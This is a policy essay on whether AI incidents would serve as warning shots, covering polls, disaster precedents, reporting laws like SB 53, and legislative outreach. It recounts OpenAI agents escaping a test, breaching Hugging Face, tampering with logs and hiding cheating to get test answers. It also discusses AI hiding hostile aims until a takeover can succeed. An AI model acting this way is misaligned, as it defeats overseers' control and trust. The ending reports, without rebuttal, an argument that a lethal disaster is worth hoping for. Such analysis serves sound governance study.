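Both disasters came to feel closer to people by almost the same amount, but only the satellite attack greatly changed what they wanted the government to do. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because satellite security is less polarizing. They also used different and more sensitive questions in the second experiment, which could explain part of the difference. Neither experiment was about AI risk, so applying the result to AI takes some guesswork. The result suggests that a danger can feel real to people before it has hurt them, but that this may not change the policies they want.

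### Polls before and after July 2026

Polls from September and October 2026 found that Americans were worried about AI and strongly favored rules for it. In the most detailed poll, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Eighty-six percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development, and 9 percent opposed them. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

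Large majorities already wanted regulation before the breach, so the summer's incidents may not explain these numbers. On 10 and 11 June, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies, and mandatory safety standards beat every alternative. The institute campaigns for such standards, but the polling company Verasight, in *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), also found overwhelming support in both parties that month. Concern was already rising in January, when Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described it as "growing rapidly" after a survey of almost 6,200 people. Any increase between spring and autumn could therefore be part of a trend that began before OpenAI's agents attacked anyone.

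Comparing different polls can suggest a trend that isn't there. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that half of registered voters in mid-September said AI was moving too fast. Three weeks later, the figure was 64 percent in an AP-NORC poll of American adults (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Opinion may have shifted in those weeks, but the pollsters also surveyed different groups, and small differences in wording can easily change results by several points.

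Repeated questions from the same pollster are much better evidence. Quinnipiac asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives. In September, 53 percent expected more harm and 34 percent more good, which the pollsters called "little changed" from March. The Hugging Face breach, the disclosures that followed it and Coxon's resignation all happened between the two polls. The similar results are the best available evidence that these incidents did not transform public opinion, though a question about daily life may not capture a change in how people see rogue agents.

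Daily measurement would be better still. Jones (2024) built a system that asks Americans every day whether they support further AI development. By the end of May 2026, it had produced 766 daily estimates from 8,551 people, or about eleven people a day. The estimate for 22 July alone would therefore be very imprecise, but comparing average support in the two months before the breach and the two months after could detect a fairly large shift.

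### Did AI matter in November?

An incident could make people care more about the views they already hold without changing those views. Political scientists call the importance people give an issue its salience, and usually measure it by asking voters which issues matter most to them. In the September poll that Gold reported, AI came last of 13 issues, the same month Coxon resigned. A former candidate who favors AI regulation had commissioned the poll for his new organization, so he had no obvious reason to want AI ranked last. Nobody asked the same voters in the spring, so AI may have become more important to them and still finished last.

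That ranking makes it unlikely that fear of rogue AI decided many votes in the November election. Democrats won control of Congress, but voters had many other reasons to choose them. Yousaf measured how mass shootings affected elections by comparing the counties where they happened with other counties, but that method would not work here because the breach did not happen to any particular community of voters.

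AI may have affected some local races for other reasons. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from February and March, 49 percent of Americans opposed new data centers in their area, and 41 percent of workers were worried about losing their jobs or some of their hours to AI. Safety researchers would have had little to do with a candidate winning votes on those issues. Even voters who fear a catastrophe may not reward politicians for preventing one, since Healy and Malhotra found that spending on disaster preparedness won the president's party no detectable votes.

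## Arguments over whether a useful AI warning will come in time

The incidents of 2026 seem to have changed public opinion very little, but people who hope for a warning shot can reply that a clearer one may still come. It would help only if it came before any irreversible harm, people recognized it as a sign of the larger danger, and governments responded to it well and soon enough.

Any of these four steps can fail. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has a 70 percent chance of succeeding if the steps before it did. The chance that all four succeed is then about 24 percent.

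Governments would have more chances to respond well if there were several incidents. With the same invented numbers, one incident has about a 34 percent chance of leading to a good response, and five independent incidents have an 88 percent chance of leading to at least one. But if the same lobbying and disbelief get in the way each time, a good response may be little more likely after five incidents than after one. Optimists and pessimists about warning shots disagree largely about how independent the responses would be.

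### Whether weaker systems will fail visibly first

Bostrom argues that nobody can learn from an irreversible catastrophe by trial and error, but this doesn't settle whether smaller failures will come first. According to *Preparing for a warning shot*, early writers on AI safety often assumed that the situation would go from seemingly fine to lost too quickly for any warning.

The essay gives several reasons to doubt this. Developers retrain and replace models often, so a model with aims of its own may expect to lose them before it is strong enough to take over, and may make a clumsy attempt while it can. Models are also much better at some things than at others, so one that is excellent at hacking might badly misjudge how people would react. And if progress is slow or stalls, there is more time for something to go wrong on a small scale. The essay concludes that warnings are more likely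 than people used to think, but it doesn't claim that they are likely.

Overconfident systems could also provide a warning. Suppose 1,000 hostile systems each need ten years to prepare a takeover but have to guess that figure. If their guesses average ten years with a standard deviation of two, the lowest will typically be about three and a half years, so the first attack would come far too early and would probably fail. With only three systems, the lowest guess would average a little over eight years. This example uses invented numbers and assumes that the systems make independent errors. A few companies build most frontier models, and copies of one model would probably make the same mistake, so the case with three systems may be more realistic.

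AI could cause harm that serves as a warning even if no system is hostile. Far more people want to rob a bank than to rule the world, and robbing a bank is easier, so criminals will probably do serious damage with AI before anyone uses it to seize a country. A well-meaning system could also make a deadly mistake.

The main reply is that a capable system with hostile aims might hide them until it could succeed. Sailors planning a mutiny have reason to obey orders until enough of the crew has joined them. An AI system would have a similar reason to behave well if it understood that people would shut it down or retrain it after a failed attempt. Years of good behavior would then not help anyone tell it apart from a harmless system.

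Some people argue that a deceptive system would probably also deceive people for gains smaller than a takeover. It might trick a chief executive into handing over the company's money, for example, and the executive would notice. But a system patient enough to plan a takeover might decide the money was not worth the risk of exposure.

On the evidence so far, AI systems do try to conceal things but are not yet very good at it. OpenAI's agents tried for days to hide their cheating, but investigators still worked out what the agents had done. That is some reason to expect more warnings from systems of similar ability, but it is much weaker evidence about systems that are better at hiding things than investigators are at finding them.

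### A worked example with invented numbers

We can roughly estimate how often a warning would come first by assuming that the severity of AI incidents follows a power law. Among incidents severe enough to draw wide attention, the share at least *x* times as severe as that threshold is then *x*^(−α), where α measures how quickly incidents become rarer as severity increases. The share at least ten times as severe is a tenth if α is 1 and about a third if α is 0.5.

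Suppose harm becomes irreversible at 1,000 times the level that draws attention. The chance that an incident large enough to draw attention is also irreversible is then (1/1000)^α, which is 0.1 percent if α is 1 and about 3.2 percent if α is 0.5. In both cases, people would almost certainly still be able to respond after the first such incident.

But incidents continue while legislators work. If four a year happen at random and a law takes two years, we should expect eight more before it passes. The chance that at least one is irreversible is 1 − e^(−8p), where p is the chance that a single incident is irreversible. This chance is about 0.8 percent if α is 1 and 22 percent if α is 0.5.

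Nobody has measured α for AI incidents, but low exponents are common in other fields. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) gives about 0.55 for the cost of nuclear accidents since 1980. Fukushima accounted for nearly 60 percent of the damage from all 174 accidents in its database. *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) gives about 0.7 for the number of people whose personal data is lost in a cyber incident, and *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reports 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses generally. *Black swans or dragon kings?* (2011) gives 0.97 for the largest insurance claims from catastrophes.

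| α | Losses with roughly this exponent | Chance that one incident is irreversible | Chance of irreversible harm within two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Large catastrophe insurance claims | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.7 | Personal data lost in cyber incidents | 0.8% | 6% |
| 0.55 | Nuclear accidents since 1980 | 2.2% | 16% |
| 0.5 | Invented | 3.2% | 22% |

The percentages in the last two columns are not forecasts, because the real exponents describe money and lost data, and none of the incidents behind them came close to ending civilization. The results also depend heavily on the factor of 1,000. If irreversible harm began at a million times the level that draws attention, even an α of 0.5 would give only a 0.1 percent chance per incident.

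The bigger problem is that the example treats each incident as a random draw from a fixed distribution. *Dark Speculation* (2025) similarly models AI catastrophes as events that arrive at a constant rate. A system that hides its aims breaks this assumption because it chooses when to act. It would avoid the moderately harmful acts that could serve as warnings and act only when it expected to succeed. If such an attack had a 1 percent chance of happening each year, it would add about 2 percentage points to the risk over two years. That is more than twice the risk from accidents when α is 1, and no one could infer it from the accidents.

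Rising capability also breaks the assumption. If today's models cannot do irreversible harm, their chance of doing it is zero, even if a curve fitted to small incidents implies otherwise. A later model may be able to, and its predecessors' record would then be a poor guide to the danger. The change could also be abrupt. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, analyzes how small random fluctuations near a critical threshold could tip an AI system into a sudden, large shift. The argument is mathematical and gives no evidence that such a threshold exists.

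*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, suggests that incidents may already be getting rarer relative to how much people use AI, while the largest losses are growing. If that continues, a given amount of AI use will produce fewer warnings, and the incidents that do happen will tend to be worse.

Safety work can have the same effect. Wheatley and colleagues found that after Three Mile Island the median damage from a nuclear accident fell by a factor of about 3.5, but very large accidents made up a bigger share of the total. They note that better control of complex systems tends to suppress small failures but often makes extreme ones larger. This is close to Christiano's worry that people who catch small AI failures early may never see a medium-sized one. Some of the fall in the median may come from better reporting, though, because reporting more small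 accidents lowers the median without making anything safer.

### Whether people would recognize a warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI as a threat to humanity, argued in 2017 that no warning would ever be clear enough. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* starts with a 1968 psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. In later versions, students responded 75 percent of the time when alone, but only 10 percent of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

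Yudkowsky's explanation is that people are afraid of looking foolish. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false. But when an alarm sounds, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it too, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He predicted that signs of approaching human-level AI would all be like the smoke, because somebody could always explain them away. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, people mostly learned that chess was easier for machines than they had thought.

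Yudkowsky also doubted that experts would see the moment coming. Enrico Fermi said in 1939 that he was 90 percent sure a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of famous AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two offered tentative answers.

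This argument is about forecasting powerful AI. Accidents are somewhat different, because a dead patient or an empty bank account is harder to explain away than a chess result. Part of the forecast also now looks wrong. Yudkowsky expected prestigious heads of AI laboratories to keep mocking fears of extinction until nearly the end, but the heads of three leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which made it much less embarrassing for others to take the danger seriously. He was right, however, that such signs would not produce agreement. President Trump was still calling the danger a hoax two months after the Hugging Face breach.

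The pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes a more basic objection in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation." In Gwern's view, people who say they will worry about AI once there is a warning shot are saying that they will worry once something convinces them to. Gwern's main example is Sydney, a version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened its users. Because Sydney could not carry out its threats, people found them funny, and Microsoft treated them as a bug to patch. Gwern expects AI systems' early attempts to deceive people or escape to look just as amateurish, and expects people to get used to them.

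The charge of circularity is fair against the claim that a warning shot will alert people to the danger, because the usual definition excludes incidents that don't. The experiments on near misses also support Gwern's expectation that many people will find a harmless failure reassuring.

One can avoid circular reasoning by naming the event beforehand and then predicting what people will do. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* tries to name such an event. Its standard is that people catch a technically impressive model subverting security measures in a way that makes sense only if the model is misaligned and trying to escape. The essay does not claim that anyone is likely to catch a model doing this, and it acknowledges that the evidence might come too late.

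OpenAI's agents met part of that standard in July 2026, when they broke out of a test environment and covered their tracks. But they seem to have done this to get the answers to a test, not to gain lasting freedom, so a skeptic can call them overeager problem solvers. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) had warned that the first signs of losing control of AI might be hard to identify. With a written standard, people can at least say which part an incident failed to meet.

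### Whether governments would act

A warning that people recognize may still not change policy. Nate Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, used COVID-19 as a test. In early 2021 he had urged people worried about AI to practice by working on biological risks. They might, for example, achieve a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make viruses more dangerous, though he said specialists would name better targets. Few scientists do such work, governments pay for much of it, and no large industry depends on it. If a pandemic that killed millions could not bring about a ban, he saw little reason to expect better for AI, where the commercial interests are enormous and the danger is harder to explain.

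One of Soares's readers, who had worked on pandemic policy in Britain, had found the government easy to influence. Another wanted to know which campaigns had failed before concluding that governments could not learn. Others listed threats that governments had taken seriously, including terrorism after September 11, the Y2K computer bug and poorly guarded Soviet nuclear weapons. Governments responded to some of these threats before any disaster. Soares had some sympathy for the idea that advisers who were junior in 2021 would have more influence by the next crisis, but he doubted that even senior advisers make much difference.

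A defender of Soares answered that AI is harder than any problem on that list, so a government would have to do better than any government ever has. Whether that is true depends on what one thinks governments need to do. They are well able to require companies to report incidents, but enforcing a worldwide halt would be much harder.

COVID-19 is also a less decisive test than Soares suggests. The pandemic was an argument for banning gain-of-function research mainly if a laboratory might have caused it, and governments never agreed about that. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges that by 2025 the United States seemed inclined to stop funding the research, though there was almost no international coordination. This partial response took about five years. In the severity example, a five-year delay with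 an α of 0.5 raises the chance of irreversible harm from 22 percent to 47 percent, while a six-month delay lowers it to 6 percent.

Yudkowsky expects poor responses in general because of what he calls the "law of continued failure." He argues that a country incompetent enough to use a nine-digit number as the password for everyone's bank account will not fix the problem after somebody steals a hundred million of those numbers, because a country able to learn from the theft would have avoided the mistake in the first place. This is false as a universal rule. Florida enforced its building rules badly before Hurricane Andrew and better afterward, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's members turned voluntary guidelines into treaties after Chernobyl. It is more plausible as a tendency, since worse natural disasters do not regularly lead governments to prepare better.

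Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks the effect of an AI disaster depends on what people already believe. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, she criticizes colleagues who expect a small disaster to bring them easy support. She finds it callous to hope for a disaster, and she doubts that one would win support without years of persuasion first.

To show why, she imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive care patients because it has decided this would reduce suffering and costs. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power failure and another a bad software update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, many people have settled on an explanation or lost interest, and others start debating end-of-life care, so the public never sees the deaths as a single event with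 a clear lesson.

ChatGPT worked much better as a warning for Elmore. She had studied language and had firm expectations about what computers could not do, so when ChatGPT held a conversation, she changed her mind about how soon dangerous AI might arrive. She soon left her job to campaign. But Elmore is only one person, and she was unusually well prepared, while many other early users just admired ChatGPT.

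Some readers thought Elmore was attacking a weak version of the idea. They agreed that groundwork matters but pointed out that political opportunities do come in bursts, so it makes sense to plan for them. She replied that she had never heard anyone in AI safety advocate that more careful version. Another reader thought accidents were valuable mainly for the technical knowledge they provide. Nobody needs persuading that air crashes are bad, but investigators learn things from the wreckage that they could not have worked out at a desk.

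Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI companies can learn in this way yet. When a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the fire's probable cause and redesign the craft. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behavior becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, an AI incident could alarm the public and prompt a sincere effort to fix the problem, and the next model might still fail in a similar way.

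### Whether the response would help

A government can also respond strongly in the wrong direction. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Most Americans already knew something of Soviet progress in weapons and rockets, and an American admiral dismissed the satellite as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch." But many people wondered whether the next one would carry a nuclear warhead. Within a year Congress passed a law that put large sums into science education, and by 1959 it had tripled the budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research.

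Sputnik harmed nobody, but after its launch American scientists got much of the money they had wanted for years. The launch also sped up a technological race. An AI incident that people blamed on China could easily speed up such a race too, because the obvious lesson would be that the United States had to get ahead.

The Iraq War is a more troubling precedent. A group of Republican foreign policy thinkers had called for overthrowing Saddam Hussein since the late 1990s. But George W. Bush ran for president promising a "humble" foreign policy, and before the September 11 attacks the group was one of several factions in his administration. Afterward, leaders feared even worse attacks, such as terrorists using smallpox, and the group could now argue that a hostile state with a history of making chemical and biological weapons was too dangerous to leave alone. The United States invaded Iraq in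 March 2003, although Iraq had played no part in the September 11 attacks and turned out to have no such weapons.

Some people worried about AI find this encouraging as well as alarming, because it shows that leaders can generalize from one disaster to a larger danger they have never seen. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that politicians could similarly use a minor catastrophe caused by a weak AI to justify a ban on superintelligence, if people in government were ready. But the advocates of invading Iraq were ready too, and preparation helps people get the policy they want after a shock whether or not they are right about the danger.

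*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, which argues for halting work toward superintelligence, considers whether various possible events would turn people against AI development. It predicts that several of them would instead lead to demand for more AI.

| Possible event | Would people blame AI development? | Response that could undermine restraint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pandemic from a pathogen designed with AI | Perhaps not, because the pathogen may show no sign of AI's help | More AI in medicine and pandemic preparation |
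| AI-assisted attack on critical infrastructure | Probably, since investigators may be able to detect AI's role | More AI for cyber defense |
| Armed robots controlling crowds | They might blame the police or the robot's manufacturer | Demand for military robots that spare soldiers' lives |
| Sudden leap in AI-written drone software | Military officials might notice, but few others | More military spending on AI |

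A cyberattack looks like the best candidate for a useful warning. The essay contrasts two earlier attacks that did not involve AI. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside computer security remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, never reached the systems that control the pipeline, but it caused shortages and panic buying and prompted a White House response. People notice disruption to their own lives more than the technical skill behind an attack. Even so, the response to an AI-assisted attack might be to buy better AI defenses, which could make hospitals and power stations safer without reducing the risk of losing control of a more capable system.

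### Whether leaders' own lives could take the place of a disaster

In August 2026, some AI safety advocates argued that these historical comparisons are misleading because most past hazards did not threaten the people in charge. A minister could wait for a dangerous drug or an unsafe factory to kill someone because the minister was unlikely to be the victim. The advocates argued that a superintelligent AI could kill everyone, including presidents and their families, and that leaders who understood this would treat it like the threat of war and act before a disaster.

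Nuclear weapons are the main precedent. Governments took them seriously before anyone had detonated one, and after the Second World War the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament. But they did not agree on the details, and both built enormous arsenals that put their own leaders at risk. A leader may see the danger clearly and still conclude that stopping alone would make it worse. An asteroid could also kill legislators, yet Congress gave astronomers a mandate to look for asteroids years before it gave them much funding. That delay is weaker evidence against the argument than it seems, because a large impact in any one lifetime is extremely unlikely.

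Another objection is that self-preservation motivates only people who already believe the danger is real. A president who thinks AI extinction is a hoax has no reason to fear for his own life, so self-preservation makes persuading him more valuable but no easier. One critic added that most people form beliefs about danger through emotion, not by working out their interests, so they need something visceral.

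The same critic thought that a realistic story, film or video game about an AI disaster might provide enough of a visceral experience without a real disaster. Experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues give this some support, but making a danger feel closer did not always change the policies people wanted, and none of the participants was a national leader.

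## What experts can do before and after an incident

Nobody can ensure that a useful warning comes in time, so experts need to choose work that will help if one comes and, ideally, even if it doesn't.

### Preparing laws and contacts

A proposal written before a disaster has a head start after it, as the Hart-Rudman plan and the IAEA's guidelines did. According to Buie-Moltz in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors built on a broader draft from June and introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. The earlier draft let them introduce the bill while people were still talking about the breach, but it was not enough to get the bill passed.

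A draft is easier to adopt if it starts from what companies have already promised. A California State Senate press release described SB 53 as putting into law the voluntary safety testing commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that claims to follow a rule already can hardly call it unworkable. But such a rule demands little more than companies had offered.

It also helps to decide early which parts of a proposal are expendable, as García Martínez advises in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. García Martínez briefs British legislators for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In California, Senator Wiener treated the shutdown requirement as expendable when he left it out of SB 53.

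Officials in a hurry also tend to call people they already know. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) gives guidance on putting SB 53 into practice, and its list of contributors shows that such contacts can lead to jobs in government and industry. One contributor now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the expert report behind SB 53, has moved to Anthropic, and one of the advisers has moved to OpenAI. The state oversees both companies.

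The main risk of drafting rules early is misjudging the danger. Ziosi describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too soon may lock in ineffective rules, and those that wait leave people exposed. SB 53 was supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence, but its reporting rules did not cover the first big incident.

### What companies have to report

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the main reporting rules. SB 53 covers roughly the same four kinds of incident as the FRONTIER Act, but it counts the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control over a model only if this causes death or injury.

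| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
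| FRONTIER Act (original bill) | Much the same as SB 53, but without the need for death or injury | 72 hours |

OpenAI's agents escaped their test without injuring anyone. They interfered with logs, which resembles the deception category in California's law, but that category requires a materially greater risk of catastrophe and excludes tests designed to bring out the behavior. California concluded that the attack did not meet the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This change of position is some evidence that an incident can weaken opposition, although a company that has already had to publicly disclose an incident also has an interest in making its rivals do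 the same.

SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months by default, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and has to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

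The EU definition, like SB 53's loss-of-control clause, requires actual harm. Sidhu and colleagues point out that industries with mature safety systems routinely collect reports of near misses, but that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. Because people often find near misses reassuring, companies are unlikely to collect these reports consistently unless they are required to.

It is also unclear what counts as one incident. A regulator could count the attack on Hugging Face by about 700 agents and the intrusions at four other services as one incident, five, or hundreds. A chart of incidents per year would look very different in each case.

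Evidence about an incident is also scattered. Hugging Face could see an intruder but could not tell whose it was. Automated monitoring also misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. Unless developers keep detailed logs of what their agents did, investigators may never find out why something went wrong.

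If companies had to report every near miss, somebody would have to read all the reports, and trivial ones could bury the important ones. Companies may also hide problems if they expect punishment for admitting them. Timothy Laseter, who teaches at the University of Virginia's business school, told Buie-Moltz that the worst outcome would be companies concealing vulnerabilities because they feared an automatic shutdown. His colleague Chris Parker suggested product recalls as a model, since companies have reasons to disclose defects in their products and face consequences if they don't.

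### Learning from air accidents

Aviation has dealt with several of these problems. Under international rules, the purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. It is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, so it can criticize the regulator too. Airlines and manufacturers lend engineers to an investigation, but the board writes the conclusions. Courts cannot use its report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

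The board cannot require anyone to follow its recommendations, but by its own count, regulators, companies and others have adopted more than 80 percent of them. This is adoption, the third level of influence, achieved with almost no formal power. The figure may somewhat overstate the board's influence, because investigators can avoid recommending things they expect others to refuse.

American aviation began to collect reports of near misses systematically only after a disaster. In December 1974 a TWA jet descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. In 1976 NASA began collecting confidential reports for the FAA, because pilots did not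 want to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

An AI version would need an investigating body independent of both the companies and the regulator. That body would also need a legal right to see the logs, so that it did not depend on a company's invitation, as METR and Redwood Research did. Even then, it might not be able to explain why a model behaved as it did.

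Confidential reports help specialists learn, but they also have a political drawback because they give the public nothing to react to. California must begin publishing anonymized annual reports of critical safety incidents by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Voters who read months later that an unnamed company lost control of a model are unlikely to call their representatives. Confidential reporting therefore suits near misses, but serious incidents should be disclosed to the public promptly, with the company named.

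### Rehearsing a disaster

On 22 and 23 June 2001, former senior officials met at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington for an exercise called Dark Winter. They played the National Security Council in three meetings that covered two weeks of a fictional smallpox attack, according to the Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*. The organizers gave them briefings, memos, newspaper summaries and video news clips, and real journalists questioned them at mock press conferences. By the end of the scenario, smallpox had infected 16,000 people in 25 states and spread to 15 other countries, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism* (2002).

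Lakoff's *Unprepared* describes the exercise as a teaching tool. Its advocates had to convince officials that an unprecedented kind of attack was a serious threat, though nobody could say how likely it was. Sam Nunn, the former senator who played the president, told Congress about the experience the following month.

In autumn 2001, after September 11 and a series of letters containing anthrax, the government ordered enough smallpox vaccine for every American. The Dark Winter exercise probably helped direct attention to smallpox, since the letters contained a different disease. But the government had already ordered 40 million doses in 2000, and it made the larger purchase only after real attacks. So the exercise may have influenced what officials bought more than whether they acted.

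Dark Winter also shows how an exercise can mislead. Its designers assumed that each infected person would at first infect about ten others, which many epidemiologists considered too high. In late 2002 the government announced a plan to vaccinate roughly 500,000 health workers, but only about 40,000 took part. An AI exercise would be even easier to criticize, because nobody has the equivalent of past outbreak data to check it against.

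In July 2004, officials in Louisiana spent five days planning for an imaginary storm, Hurricane Pam, that flooded New Orleans and killed about 60,000 people. They agreed on how to organize rescues and shelters, but not on how to evacuate people without cars, and FEMA put off some of the follow-up work because it lacked money. Hurricane Katrina struck 13 months later. Rescuers used parts of the draft plan, but many people without cars were still in the city. An exercise is much more useful if it ends with a budget and a person responsible for each problem it reveals.

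Experts can also demonstrate a danger with a real AI model in a sealed system. This answers the objection that the organizers scripted the outcome, but an official who sees the model safely contained may leave reassured.

### Briefing legislators now

ControlAI's staff met British legislators one by one without waiting for an incident, explained the risk of extinction from AI, and asked them to sign a statement supporting binding rules on the most powerful systems. lgonza reports in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* that 125 had signed by May 2026, after about sixteen months and more than 160 meetings. Of the legislators who did not already support the campaign when briefed, about 48.5 percent signed. About three staff members did this work, starting with no contacts in Parliament.

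The first ten or so signatures were the hardest to get, according to García Martínez. Staffers and legislators had told the campaigners that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing their colleagues to the campaigners, and the campaign grew faster. After one legislator interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez began bringing up concrete next steps earlier in conversations.

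Outsiders cannot easily check what persuaded people to sign, although the signatures themselves can be checked because the point of signing was to take a public position. Legislators who agree to a meeting are probably more open to the message than those who refuse, and García Martínez acknowledges that visible harms such as sexualized deepfakes also increased interest. ControlAI could test its effect by choosing at random which legislators to approach first and comparing them with the rest a few months later.

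lgonza calls the campaign among the fastest in recent British politics, and discloses belonging to a community that collaborates with ControlAI. The evidence for that ranking is weaker than it looks. The 125 include 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and only about half of the remaining 93 are members of the House of Commons (MPs). Counting MPs alone gives a different picture:

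| Campaign | What MPs were backing | MPs | Period | MPs per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ControlAI | Binding AI rules | About 46 | 16 months | About 35 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 192 | About 5.5 years | About 35 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | About 12 months | About 87 |
| The Big Ask | A motion for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | About 118 |

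ControlAI was promoting a much less familiar cause, so matching Zero Hour is still impressive. But García Martínez counts meetings from September 2024, while lgonza counts from December 2024. With the earlier date, ControlAI's rate falls to about 28 MPs a year.

ControlAI's campaign has produced legislative proposals as well as signatures. In March 2026, before Claude Mythos and the Hugging Face breach, eleven MPs co-sponsored an amendment by Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, that would let ministers shut down data centers or AI systems in an emergency. In September Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government said the bill was not the right approach.

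This is partly because British ministers control most of what Parliament passes, and companies have much better access to ministers. lgonza counts at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one with ControlAI. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job, but backbench support probably won't be enough while ministers hear mostly from industry.

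### When to raise the alarm

Suppose 20 AI incidents reach the news in a year, and two of them are good evidence that developers are losing control of their models. An expert who presents all 20 as proof will seem wrong about 18 of them, and people may stop listening before the two that matter happen. If she stays silent about all of them to protect her reputation, she misses the chance to point out those two.

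In March 1998, astronomers announced that a large asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028, and had to withdraw the warning a day later. The next year they adopted a public scale from 0 to 10 that combines the chance of an impact with the damage it would do. They could then report a new asteroid at level 1 without causing alarm. AI has no such standard scale, and creating one would let experts comment on small incidents without treating each as a catastrophe.

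Simon MacDougall, a privacy and AI specialist, said at a conference in Dublin that timing, public pressure and media reaction can matter more than an event's size (Bracy, 2026, *AI risks are here*). Experts therefore have a reason to describe each incident accurately when it happens instead of saving their credibility for a big one.

Exaggeration is risky even when the underlying worry is sound. In 2023 an American Air Force colonel told a conference that an AI drone in a simulation had killed its operator for interfering with its mission. The story spread worldwide before he explained that he had misspoken and that the simulation had never happened. Anyone who had used it as evidence then had to retract it. What OpenAI's agents did is likewise alarming enough without exaggeration, and saying that they were trying to win their freedom gives critics an easy error to correct.

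### Hoping for a disaster

Some people worried about AI have said they hope for a limited disaster. They argue that an accident that killed 1,000 people would save about 80 million lives in expectation if it reduced the chance of human extinction by even one percentage point.

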